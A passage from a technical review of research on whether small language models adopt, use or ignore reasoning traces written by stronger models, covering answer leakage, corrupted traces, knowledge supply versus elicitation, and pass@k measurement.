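### Adopting, using or ignoring a trace

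The small model can adopt the trace's conclusion, use the steps to reach its own conclusion, or fail to use the trace. Even with the answer removed, a trace still has a conclusion to adopt if the remaining text makes the answer recognisable. The table shows what to expect from each behaviour when researchers alter a trace written for the question the model is answering.

| What the reader does | Correct trace | Trace leading to a wrong answer | Trace cut short | Sentences shuffled |
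|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the conclusion | Right answer | The trace's wrong answer | Unaided score, once the conclusion is no longer recognisable | Little change if the conclusion is still recognisable |
| Uses the steps | Right answer | Right answer if the reader notices the error, otherwise usually the trace's wrong answer | Above the unaided score if the reader can complete the missing steps | Lower score if the steps build on one another |
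| Fails to use it | Unaided score, or lower if the text distracts | The same | The same | The same |

Shuffling the trace's sentences is mainly useful for questions that involve calculation. If a question depends on a single fact, the small model can find that fact whatever order the sentences are in.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting a trace short and inserting an error test different things. Cutting the trace shows whether the model needs the reasoning, while inserting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next.

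### Why wrong traces are the best test

When a small model answers correctly after reading a correct trace, it may have known the answer already. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) argue in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* that agreement on a wrong answer is more informative, because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

Some wrong options do attract many models, so the test needs a comparison with the unaided reader. Suppose the reader picks the trace's wrong option in a share p of cases with the trace and p₀ without it. If it follows the trace in a share c of cases and otherwise answers as before, then p = c + (1 − c)p₀, and so

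c = (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

A small model that picks the wrong option 10% of the time without the trace and 55% of the time with it would be following the trace in half of all cases.

But following a wrong trace does not prove that the answer leaked. Suppose the trace for the iodine-131 question gives 24 days as two half-lives instead of three. Halving 800 MBq twice gives 200 MBq, which is option D. A reader could pick D by copying "200" from the text, or by accepting the false step and doing the halving correctly itself. Both count towards c, so c measures how much the reader depends on the trace but not how it uses it.

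A right answer after a wrong trace is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the trace or corrected it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by hiding the question, so the model had only the corrupted reasoning. Models, especially larger ones, still sometimes answered correctly, so they must have corrected the error using the rest of the trace.

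The source of the errors also matters, because a writer model's natural mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where the reader might have made the same mistake alone. Planted errors avoid this problem but are difficult to produce. Aggarwal and colleagues asked four writer models to insert one fatal error into their own traces without changing the tone or length. One of them, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, often returned a correct trace instead. Two people and a language model then checked 1,000 of the corrupted traces. They agreed on 925 and judged about a quarter of those too incoherent to count as an attempt at the question.

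Aggarwal and colleagues gave the traces to seven reader models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. On average, correct traces fixed 64% to 74% of a reader's errors, depending on the benchmark, and corrupted traces changed 28% to 49% of its right answers to wrong ones. Larger size did little to prevent this. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, corrupted traces changed 26% to 34% of the two smallest readers' right answers to wrong ones, compared with 36% to 38% for the largest reader, Llama-3.1-70B.

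The share of errors fixed is probably inflated, because the unaided scores are implausibly low. Llama-3.1-70B solved only 304 of 833 school-level problems from GSM8K, although Pushkin and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B solves 88.6% of that benchmark. The prompt asked for a final answer only, so the readers probably didn't write out any working, and the trace supplied it. Gemma 3 12B answered only 50 of 757 four-option science questions correctly (7%), where guessing would give 25%, so many of its errors were presumably unreadable replies. Traces fixed 95% of its errors on those questions, the highest rate of any reader.

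The figures for corrupted traces show that wrong traces do harm, but they can't be used to calculate c. This is because they include every switch from a right answer to a wrong one, whether or not the reader gave the answer the trace led to.

### Five models with the same trace

*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested whether models agree more when they share a trace. It used five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, each with a patient note and a request to calculate a clinical value. Each model wrote a trace for every question. A separate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then deleted the sentences that stated the answer and left the rest word for word.

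Pal and colleagues put this text where the reader's own reasoning would go and closed the reasoning section, so the reader began its answer immediately. A model is probably more likely to follow text in that position than a retrieved passage in the prompt.

Agreement between models rose from 25% to 66%. It rose from 54% to 62% on another task, where models described the rule behind five examples. The table gives the percentage of MedCalc-Bench questions that each reader answered correctly.

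| Reader model | No reasoning | Own reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B's traces | OpenThinker-7B's traces | GPT-OSS-20B's traces | QwQ-32B's traces | DAPO-Qwen-32B's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10 | 14 | – | 21 | 26 | 34 | 31 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18 | 24 | 15 | – | 44 | 37 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45 | 43 | 24 | 26 | – | 39 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 36 | 38 | 30 | 26 | 40 | – | 40 |
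| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38 | 41 | 34 | 25 | 44 | 37 | – |

The smallest model gained 20 percentage points from QwQ-32B's traces and ended only 4 points below QwQ-32B. Weaker models' traces lowered stronger models' scores by a similar amount. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 43% to 26% with OpenThinker-7B's traces and to 24% with Nemotron's. With 100 questions, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not drops this large.

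With OpenThinker-7B's traces, the other four models scored between 21% and 26%, close to OpenThinker-7B's own 24%. Three of them would have done much better with no reasoning. This is consistent with the readers mostly adopting the writer's result. With Nemotron's traces, the two 32-billion-parameter readers did somewhat better, at 30% and 34%, but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

The models also converged on the same wrong answers. Pal and colleagues show this in a chart, and a minimum rate can be worked out from their other numbers. Two models can agree on the right answer no more often than the less accurate one is right, and average accuracy was at most about 41% in any condition. With shared traces, the models agreed 66% of the time, so at least a quarter of all comparisons must have ended in the same wrong answer. Without shared traces, they agreed only 25% of the time, counting both right and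 wrong answers.

Some of these answers may have been marked "wrong" only because the benchmark's answer key has errors. A corrected version of MedCalc-Bench appeared after the main analysis, and Pal and colleagues report that agreement followed the same pattern on it. But agreement between models doesn't depend on the key, so this check gives little evidence of how many shared answers were really wrong.

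Pal and colleagues also ran the test with the answer sentences left in. Nemotron scored 41% with QwQ-32B's traces, 39% with GPT-OSS-20B's and 38% with DAPO-Qwen-32B's. Removing those sentences lowered its scores by 7, 13 and 7 points, respectively. Removing them from QwQ-32B's traces lowered the four larger models' scores by only 1 to 4 points. Nemotron, the smallest model, relied most on the explicit answer, but without it still scored 12 to 20 points higher than with its own reasoning.

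That remaining gain could come from the reasoning steps or from an answer that was still recognisable in the trace. Even if it came from the steps, the trace may have supplied the formula and the patient's values, so that the small model only had to do the arithmetic.

Traces can also become easier to follow without becoming more accurate. Pal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedCalc-Bench by reinforcement learning. Agreement between the five models when they read its traces rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained the same way, agreement and accuracy both rose, with accuracy increasing from 25% to 44%.

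### When the steps and the stated answer disagree

One way to test whether a model uses a trace's steps or adopts its stated conclusion is to give it a trace whose steps lead to one answer and whose last line states another. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, made such traces from GSM8K's reference solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". The table shows the results for two small models, in per cent.

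| Steps | Stated answer | Qwen2.5-3B: right answer | Qwen2.5-3B: stated wrong answer | Qwen3-8B: right answer | Qwen3-8B: stated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | – | 99 | – |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 56 | 35 | 65 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 95 | 5 | 92 |

The answer stated in the trace's last line mattered far more than the steps. Errors in the steps lowered scores by at most 5 points when the last line was right, while a wrong last line lowered them by 60 points or more even when every step was correct. The steps still had some influence, since both models followed a wrong last line less often when the steps contradicted it.

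Larger models relied much less on the last line. When the steps were correct but the last line was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B was never right and Mistral-7B was right 2% of the time, compared with 39% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 94% for Qwen2.5-32B. An explicit answer left in a trace by mistake could therefore determine a small model's answer.

Answer-stripped traces should not contain a line stating the answer, so Garcia's results without that line are more relevant here. Corrupting the final third of the solution, including the stated answer, cut Qwen2.5-3B's score from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same corruption lowered the score only from 96% to 92%, and Qwen3-8B's from 99.7% to 97%. Without a stated answer to copy, both models apparently worked out at least the end of the solution themselves.

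This is good evidence that small models use the steps of an answer-stripped trace only if they couldn't have solved the problems from the question alone. Garcia's control gave the models only the question, which should show whether they could, but its scores are too low to be credible. Qwen2.5-7B got only 10%, far below what it normally scores on GSM8K. The control probably didn't let the models write out their working, though they may have been able to when they read the stripped solutions.

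Removing a line can also disrupt the reply. When Garcia replaced the answer with a neutral sentence, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 61% to 27%. An earlier replacement sentence, about checking the calculation, led the same model to put a minus sign before 94 of 100 answers.

### Continuing a stronger model's reasoning

A small model that can reason from a trace should be able to continue a good solution from partway through. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this with ten reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they chose mathematics problems that it solved at most once in eight attempts. They then started the model's reasoning with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace (from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-235B) and let it continue.

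On the problems that were too hard for all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2% on average across the four lengths. Even 9.2% may not be an improvement, because a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts already has a 12.5% success rate on it.

Scores were higher when Li and Goyal used each model's own set of hard problems, but many of the partial traces already contained the correct answer. For three small models, the table compares the score with the percentage of partial traces that contained the answer. R1-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Llama-8B are two of DeepSeek's small versions of R1.

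| Share of trace shown | R1-Qwen-1.5B: solved | R1-Qwen-1.5B: answer in trace | Qwen3-1.7B: solved | Qwen3-1.7B: answer in trace | R1-Llama-8B: solved | R1-Llama-8B: answer in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 23.1 | 17.2 | 23.7 | 11.8 | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| 60 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 34.8 | 20.6 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| 80 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 42.8 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 34.8 |

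Given 80% of the trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved fewer problems than there were traces containing the answer, so it must have missed or rejected some correct answers. The other two models solved 9 to 15 points more than copying would explain. But the problems were chosen in a way that allowed these models to solve up to 12.5% unaided, which is nearly as large as that gain, so successfully continuing the trace can account for few of their solutions.

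Scores were higher on programming problems, so Li and Goyal tested how much the continued reasoning contributed by making the models answer immediately after the partial trace. Two models of 1.5 billion parameters gained almost nothing from continuing, averaging 36.2% and 37.3% when they continued and 35.9% and 36.7% when they did not. R1-Llama-8B gained more, scoring 54.4% when it continued and 44.3% when it did not.

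These results make cutting the trace early a less promising way to prevent answer leakage, because a small model may be unable to finish a solution that was cut early enough to hide the answer. But competition problems are an extreme case. An exam question in radiation biology may need only one or two more steps after the cut, which a small model might manage.

Li and Goyal also inserted reasoning about a different question, which resembles what happens when an index returns an irrelevant trace. They used problems that all 15 models in their wider study always solved unaided. With the unrelated reasoning inserted, Qwen3-1.7B still solved 98.4%, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 60.6%, and AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, solved 33.4%.

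The damage was greatest when the foreign text came first. R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 44% of the problems in that case, but 89% when it kept its own opening paragraph before the foreign text. Models usually restate the question in that paragraph, so anyone who retrieves traces could try repeating the question after them, which adds little text.

### When relevant text does not help

Small models may also fail to use text that contains the answer. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave four models of 360 million to 7 billion parameters factual questions, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Pandey scored the questions a model had answered correctly without help separately from those it had not. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer almost exactly.

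| Reader model | Correct with passage, if wrong without (%) | Correct with passage, if right without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6 | 58.4 |

The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, answered no questions correctly when given a passage. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 4.2 points overall, after subtracting the right answers it lost. Accepting longer replies that contained the answer would raise its score from 14.6% to about 21%.

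Pandey concludes that small models mostly can't use what they retrieve, but many of the passages were probably irrelevant. The collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it supplied a passage with the answer for 75.6% of the questions. A passage counted if it included the right words, so any mention of Denmark would do for a question about where the Jutland Peninsula is. The best search program found such a passage in its top 20 results for only 23% of the questions, which suggests that most of the other passages were about something else. Pandey acknowledges that some mentions may be incidental, and found little change after dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages, but 15% may be far too few.

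Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer in 24% of its failures. Pandey counts these refusals as failures because the answer appeared in the passage, but some may have been reasonable if the passage mentioned the right words only in passing. In the Argonne study, by contrast, chunks raised every small model's score on the generated questions. Small models can evidently use relevant text, at least when they only have to choose an option.

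Pandey's evidence that added text distracts small models is stronger. Qwen2.5-7B lost 42% of its previously right answers and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 57%. Some loss is inevitable, because accuracy on these questions started at 100% by definition and could only fall. But in a smaller test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5% without retrieval and 12.5% with it, even when the prompt allowed it to ignore the passages.

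Long traces can distract more capable models too. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's traces on other problems as worked examples, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of examples grew. The paper identifies two causes. When an example closely resembled the test problem, the models treated the two as the same and copied intermediate steps word for word. In other cases, they failed to extract the example's strategy and apply it to the new problem.

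Copying of this kind may explain the losses on the mathematical questions of the ASTRO exam. It also means that a closer match is not always better, because retrieval tends to return the traces that a model is most likely to mistake for a solution to its own problem. To prevent this, *From Harm to Help* has the model first turn the examples into general insights and then use those to solve the problem. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME by 14%, and is consistent with the finding that small models did better with rewritten traces than with raw ones.

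Failed attempts within a trace are another source of harm. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that they bias the reasoning that follows, even after the model has backtracked. Removing them from traces that had led to wrong answers raised accuracy substantially. Those were the models' own traces, but a small model seems unlikely to be better at ignoring another model's failed attempts.

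### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. In *ReTraceQA*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2026) had experts check small models' reasoning on common-sense questions. The models reached right answers this way in 14% to 24% of cases. When strong language models judged the reasoning as well as the answer, the small models' scores fell by up to 25%.

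The small models in that study had no retrieved traces, but the finding affects how to interpret any gain from traces. If traces raise accuracy by ten points, some or all of the additional right answers could come with flawed reasoning. The small model might have picked the option the trace favoured and then written a poor justification for it.

Training experiments can also separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the answers. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained two models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on questions paired with correct answers but deliberately wrong steps. The wrong steps did not consistently make the models' answers worse.

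Judging the reader's reasoning as well as its answer would catch some of these cases, but it works poorly with own-question traces, because the reader can copy a sound solution from its prompt and get full marks for it. With other-question traces, the reader has to adapt the reasoning to new facts or numbers, so a sound written solution is much better evidence that it understood the method.

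## Supplied knowledge and elicited ability

When a small model reasons soundly from a trace to the right answer, the trace may have given it knowledge it lacked (knowledge supply) or brought out knowledge or skill it already had (elicitation). The difference affects what to build. If traces supply knowledge, textbook passages might work as well, and the collection has to cover whatever users ask. If traces elicit ability, a better prompt or some extra training might achieve the same gain without a collection.

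### Telling the two apart

Suppose a reader model gets a question wrong alone and right with a trace, and deleting one fact or method from the trace makes the answer wrong again. The gain is knowledge supply if the reader cannot state that fact or apply that method when asked to in a fresh prompt, without the trace or the question, and elicitation if it can. The two explanations predict different results in several experiments.

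| Experiment | If traces supply knowledge | If traces elicit ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the reader directly about the trace's key facts | It mostly fails | It mostly succeeds |
| Have the reader recall relevant facts before it answers, with no trace | Little gain | Part of the gain |
| Let the reader answer many times with no trace | The right answer stays rare | The right answer turns up in some replies |
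| Use traces by a model that knows no more than the reader but reasons better | Little gain | Some gain |

Giving the reader a fact that it can state when asked, but does not recall while solving the problem, counts as elicitation. However, whether a model can state a fact depends on how the question is asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model can usually complete the fact, or answer a question about it, after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counts a fact as known only if the model usually answers each of four questions correctly, with two wordings in each direction. For example, the model has to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, and also the band that played its first gig at that club.

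Many facts fall between the two definitions, since a model may encode a fact but fail to recall it. A trace that states such a fact elicits it under the looser definition and supplies it under the stricter one. The most useful test is probably a plain question in the direction the problem requires, without answer options. Options make the test too easy. Nearly all of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse when they picked it from a list.

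The number of facts a model encodes also depends on its size. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. A trace cannot help a model recall a fact it never stored, so traces more likely help models as small as TinyLlama by supplying knowledge than by eliciting it, at least on questions that depend on facts.

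Methods are harder to classify. In the iodine-131 example, a reader might correctly halve 800 three times when instructed to, yet divide by three when given only the question. The reader can already halve, so a trace that gets it to do so elicits a skill. But the trace also supplies the information that halving is the right method here, and choosing the method may be the hard part of the problem. Asking the reader which method suits the question can test this. If it can't identify the method, the trace has supplied a judgement, even though every fact and operation in the trace was familiar.

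A trace that only fixes the format of an answer neither supplies knowledge nor elicits ability. Suppose a small model working unaided calculates 100 MBq but doesn't name the matching option, B, and a tidy trace leads it to do so. The first reply already showed the ability, so marking the same replies by hand would remove the gain. But if the unaided model rambles until it runs out of tokens, it never solves the problem, so a trace that keeps it focused enough to reach the answer elicits ability.

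A leaked answer is also information the reader lacked. To keep leakage separate, only statements that would help with other questions should count as supplied knowledge. This rule works for calculations, but some exam questions ask for a single general fact, and stating that fact both supplies knowledge and gives away the answer.

### What evaluators call elicitation

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities use "elicitation" more broadly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Evaluators want to detect capabilities in this sense, which a careless test may miss. Under one developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), elicitation therefore includes extra training, better prompts, several copies of the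 model working together, and "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance".

Testers give models these aids out of caution, because people who misuse a model can use them too. The aids can change scores a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluator METR in which, on certain tasks for agents, differences in elicitation changed scores much more than differences between model versions. It argues that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration if it omits how testers elicited the capability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats its own scores, which come from one simple set-up, as a conservative lower bound.

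Scores with retrieved traces aren't lower bounds on the small model's ability. If a prompt contains nothing about the problem, a right answer shows that the model can solve it. But a trace written for the question contains much of the solution, so the score measures the writer model, the search index and the reader model together. SmolLM3's 89.4% on the non-mathematical ASTRO questions also measures a whole system, and is weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

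*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) similarly concludes that scaffolding "does not replace raw reasoning capability; it reallocates it". Scaffolds here are the instructions and helper programs that strong models write for weaker ones. They produced large gains over 72 runs, but the weaker models still failed, mainly on problems that the strong models could not fully reduce to rules, such as working out what one person believes about another's beliefs when someone is being deceptive.

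The combined score can still be the right one for assessing risk, because anyone can copy stored traces and use them with a small model on a private computer, even after losing access to the model that wrote them. But evaluators should then attribute the score to the whole system.

### Facts from a stronger model's trace

The most direct attempt to separate knowledge from reasoning is KRUX, a set of experiments in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A writer model first answers a test question. DeepSeek-R1 then turns the writer's trace into a list of general facts, with instructions to leave out anything specific to the question. The reader model gets the same question with this list, which the prompt introduces as knowledge points that could be helpful. KRUX therefore supplies the facts from own-question traces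 without the reasoning steps.

The readers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues also trained versions of both on larger models' traces in mathematics, science, or both. They tested the models on all 448 four-option science questions in the full GPQA set, a selection from the broader MMLU-Pro, and laboratory biology questions from LabBench. Each score with facts is the average of five runs with the facts listed in different orders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and a dash means no score was reported.

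| Reader model | Source of the facts | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LabBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No facts | 35.3 | – | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own trace | 34.2 | 59.0 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its mathematics-trained version | 36.9 | 63.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2 | 68.9 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No facts | 28.1 | – | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Its own trace | 29.1 | 47.7 | 34.4 |
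| Llama-3.1-8B | Its mathematics-trained version | 29.7 | 53.9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6 | 60.5 | 42.3 |

R1's facts raised GPQA scores by 11.9 percentage points for Qwen and 15.4 for Llama, which started only 3 points above chance. By the earlier guessing formula, the share of questions the models could answer without guessing rose from about 14% to 30% for Qwen and from about 4% to 25% for Llama. Facts from the models' own traces changed scores by at most 1.5 points.

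Both readers also did better with R1's facts than their specially trained versions did without them. Those versions reached at most 41.6% (Qwen) and 39.4% (Llama) on GPQA. Li and colleagues conclude that getting the right knowledge is a key bottleneck for small models in science. The trained versions also gained 11 to 18 points when given R1's facts, with the best reaching 54.7%, so better reasoning did not remove the need for that knowledge.

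(The trained versions' baseline scores need checking. For all six, the reported GPQA and LabBench scores without facts are identical, to two decimal places, to the scores with facts from their own traces. One set of labels is probably wrong. The error may be small, since another table gives one of these models 40.6% on GPQA without facts instead of 40.8%.)

"Getting hold of" knowledge could mean being supplied with new knowledge or retrieving what is already there, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not distinguish the two. R1's list may contain facts that Qwen never learned, or facts that Qwen has but struggles to retrieve. In both cases, the list makes the problem easier by narrowing the search.

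### Asking about the facts directly

Li and colleagues investigated this with the mathematics-trained versions. Training on mathematics should add few scientific facts, yet it raised scores on science questions. They suspected these versions were better at recalling facts the original models also had.

To test this, they extracted facts from the mathematics-trained versions' traces and had a language model turn each fact into a multiple-choice question with one right answer and four to six wrong ones. One question asks what causes hyperfine structure in a type of spectroscopy. The table shows how often the original and trained models answered correctly.

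| Source of the facts | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics-trained Qwen | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces on GPQA | 72.3 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| Traces on MMLU-Pro | 82.5 | 81.5 | 74.5 | 74.1 |

The original models did about as well as the trained versions, so training apparently added few of these facts. But the original models still scored higher on MMLU-Pro when given the trained versions' facts than when given facts from their own traces, by 4.6 points for Qwen and 6.2 for Llama. On GPQA, the gains were 2.7 and 0.6 points, too close to the variation between runs to mean much.

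The MMLU-Pro result is the study's best evidence for elicitation. A model with no more scientific knowledge than the reader, but more practice at reasoning, apparently chose more useful facts. The evidence is limited, though, because the original models did not know all the facts. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, Qwen's score of 72.3% with five to seven options means that it knew about two thirds of them. The rest could have been new to it. The trained version had written the facts itself but scored no better, so some of the facts may be false or some of the questions badly worded. The questions also test whether a model recognises a fact, which Calderon and colleagues found easier than recalling it.

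Leakage is another possible explanation. The trained versions answer more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than the originals, so passing on their answers would raise the originals' scores. By the earlier leakage formula, the facts would have to reveal the trained version's answer to 59% of the questions to explain Qwen's whole gain, and to 52% to explain Llama's. Those shares are high, so leakage seems unlikely to explain all of either gain, but it could explain part.

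The larger omission is that Li and colleagues asked these direct questions only about the mathematics-trained versions' facts, not about R1's, which produced the largest gains. If Qwen could answer most questions about R1's facts, its 12-point gain on GPQA would come largely from elicitation or leakage. If it failed most of them, it would be much more likely that the facts supplied knowledge Qwen lacked. R1's lists already exist, so this experiment would take little extra work.

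### Whether the facts leak the answer

A list of facts could reveal the answer, so Li and colleagues tested for this by giving each model the facts from its own trace. They argue that a material change in the score would point to leaked steps or answers, and they found no significant change.

This check cannot detect a leaked answer. Suppose Qwen gets 35 of 100 questions right, and the facts from its traces reveal all 100 of its answers. Qwen would then choose the same options and get the same 35 right. By the earlier leakage formula, the gain is proportional to the difference in accuracy between the writer and the reader, so it is zero when they are the same model. R1 is far more accurate than Qwen, so the same leakage from R1's facts would raise Qwen's score. Assuming R1 got 75% of the GPQA questions right, its facts would need to reveal its answers to 30% of them to account for Qwen's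 whole gain, and 33% to account for Llama's.

The check still suggests that DeepSeek-R1 did not add knowledge of its own when it extracted the facts from every trace. If it had, Qwen's and Llama's scores would probably have risen when they were given facts from their own traces, but the scores stayed flat. This also suggests that a list of facts does not help simply by making replies tidier.

The published examples show that leakage can happen. One GPQA question describes a therapy in which a molecule called a Morpholino makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene. The task is to choose which of four structures (a lariat, antisense, R-loops or a polyA tail) is not involved. The last of the five facts from Qwen's trace, that using a Morpholino in this way does not involve R-loops, is a general statement but also answers the question.

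R1's list for the same question is less direct. It describes R-loops as not directly involved in splicing and the polyA tail as unrelated to the skipping mechanism, but links lariats to splicing and antisense molecules to this kind of therapy. Someone who knew no biology could use the list to narrow the four options to two.

Other lists reveal less. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues include a question about why an electric motor needs variable voltage when its supply frequency varies. R1's answer is that varying the voltage avoids saturation. The two facts shown concern the motor's speed and the need for a constant ratio of voltage to frequency "for optimal operation". Neither mentions saturation, and the second might suggest a wrong option, that variable voltage increases efficiency.

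Facts that never hint at an option can still help, because the choice of which facts to list carries information. Suppose the reader already knows 200 facts about gene splicing. Someone who has solved the question can convey up to log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits by picking out one of them, and choosing among four equally likely options takes only 2 bits. A real list will convey much less than this maximum, but R1 wrote its trace to solve this question, so the list shows which facts matter. Working out which facts matter is part of the problem. This is elicitation by the definition above, because the reader already had the facts. But it depends on a stronger model having solved the same question, and a better prompt could not replace it.

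Li and colleagues give three replies to the concern about leakage. The first is a manual review. They had three models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-3-Flash and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model) extract facts from the same 300 traces, then compared the lists without knowing which model had written each one. They report that no list referred to a specific option, exposed the final answer or departed from the trace. This is good evidence that the lists rarely state an answer outright. But if a list like Qwen's on the Morpholino would have passed, the standard for "exposing" an answer was too lenient. They also did not measure how often someone could pick the answer from the list without seeing the question.

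The second reply is that the results do not depend on the extractor. With DeepSeek-R1 as extractor, R1's traces raised GPQA scores by 13.0 points for Qwen and 14.5 for Llama, compared with the readers' own traces. With the other two models as extractors, the gains were 8.5 and 11.7 points for Qwen and 10.5 and 12.5 for Llama. The extractor was therefore probably not the main source of the extra knowledge. Leakage is still possible, because all three extractors worked from the same traces and could have passed on the same hints.

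The third reply is an experiment in which Li and colleagues mixed each MMLU-Pro question's own facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject and shuffled them. They argue that if a question's own facts were mainly steps towards one particular answer, adding the other facts should greatly reduce or remove the gain. The table compares the gains, in percentage points, over using facts from the reader's own trace.

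| Reader model | R1's facts for the question | The same, mixed with neighbours' facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen, science-trained | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen, mathematics-trained | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, trained on both | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama, science-trained | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama, mathematics-trained | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama, trained on both | 8.9 | 5.3 |

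All eight gains shrank, by about a third on average. More importantly, the prompt still contained the question's own facts. A fact that reveals the answer still does so among facts about other questions, as long as the reader can find it. The experiment shows that the readers can cope with some irrelevant text, which is useful because real searches return plenty of it. Testing for leakage would have required giving the readers only the neighbours' facts, which would also have made KRUX a test of traces from other questions.

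The KRUX paper's stated limitations are closer to what the evidence supports. The paper names unwanted leakage as a risk. It also says that the gains are an upper bound and may overstate the benefit of recall itself, because the lists of facts narrow the search for an answer. KRUX shows that a stronger model's facts can help small models a great deal even without the reasoning steps, but it doesn't show how much of that help comes from supplying missing knowledge, eliciting knowledge the small model already has, or leaking answers.

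### Many attempts without the trace

Repeated sampling tests for elicitation without any traces. The reader answers each question many times, and the test is whether the right answer ever appears. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k replies is right. If the reader gives n replies to a question and c of them are right, the standard estimate for that question is

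pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies out of n. If a reader's pass@k without traces catches up with its pass@k with traces as k grows, the traces mainly made existing abilities show up more often. If the gap stays open, the traces may have added something.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly made models quicker to find solutions they could already produce, whereas distillation let models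 solve problems that had been out of reach. Training on a stronger model's traces can therefore add new ability, but this doesn't show that putting the traces in a prompt does the same.

A model given many attempts may reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the untrained model's reasoning for its correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. This check is practical where answers are numbers and lucky guesses are rare.

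On multiple-choice questions, luck takes over. Ten random guesses among the seven options of the Argonne study's generated questions include the right one with probability

1 − (6/7)¹⁰ = 0.79,

and with four options the figure is 94%. A reader that knows nothing would appear to have the ability to answer most of the test. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

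The simplest remedy is to remove the options and have the reader write the answer, but many exam questions make no sense without them ("Which of the following is not involved?"). *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the options of several questions. Pooling five seven-option questions gives 35 options, and ten independent random guesses would include the right one 25% of the time, which is less often than with seven options but still far from negligible. The drop in accuracy from ordinary multiple choice to pooling, which the paper calls "elimination credit", also shows how much a model relies on ruling out options, because a model that recognises the right answer should find it in either format.

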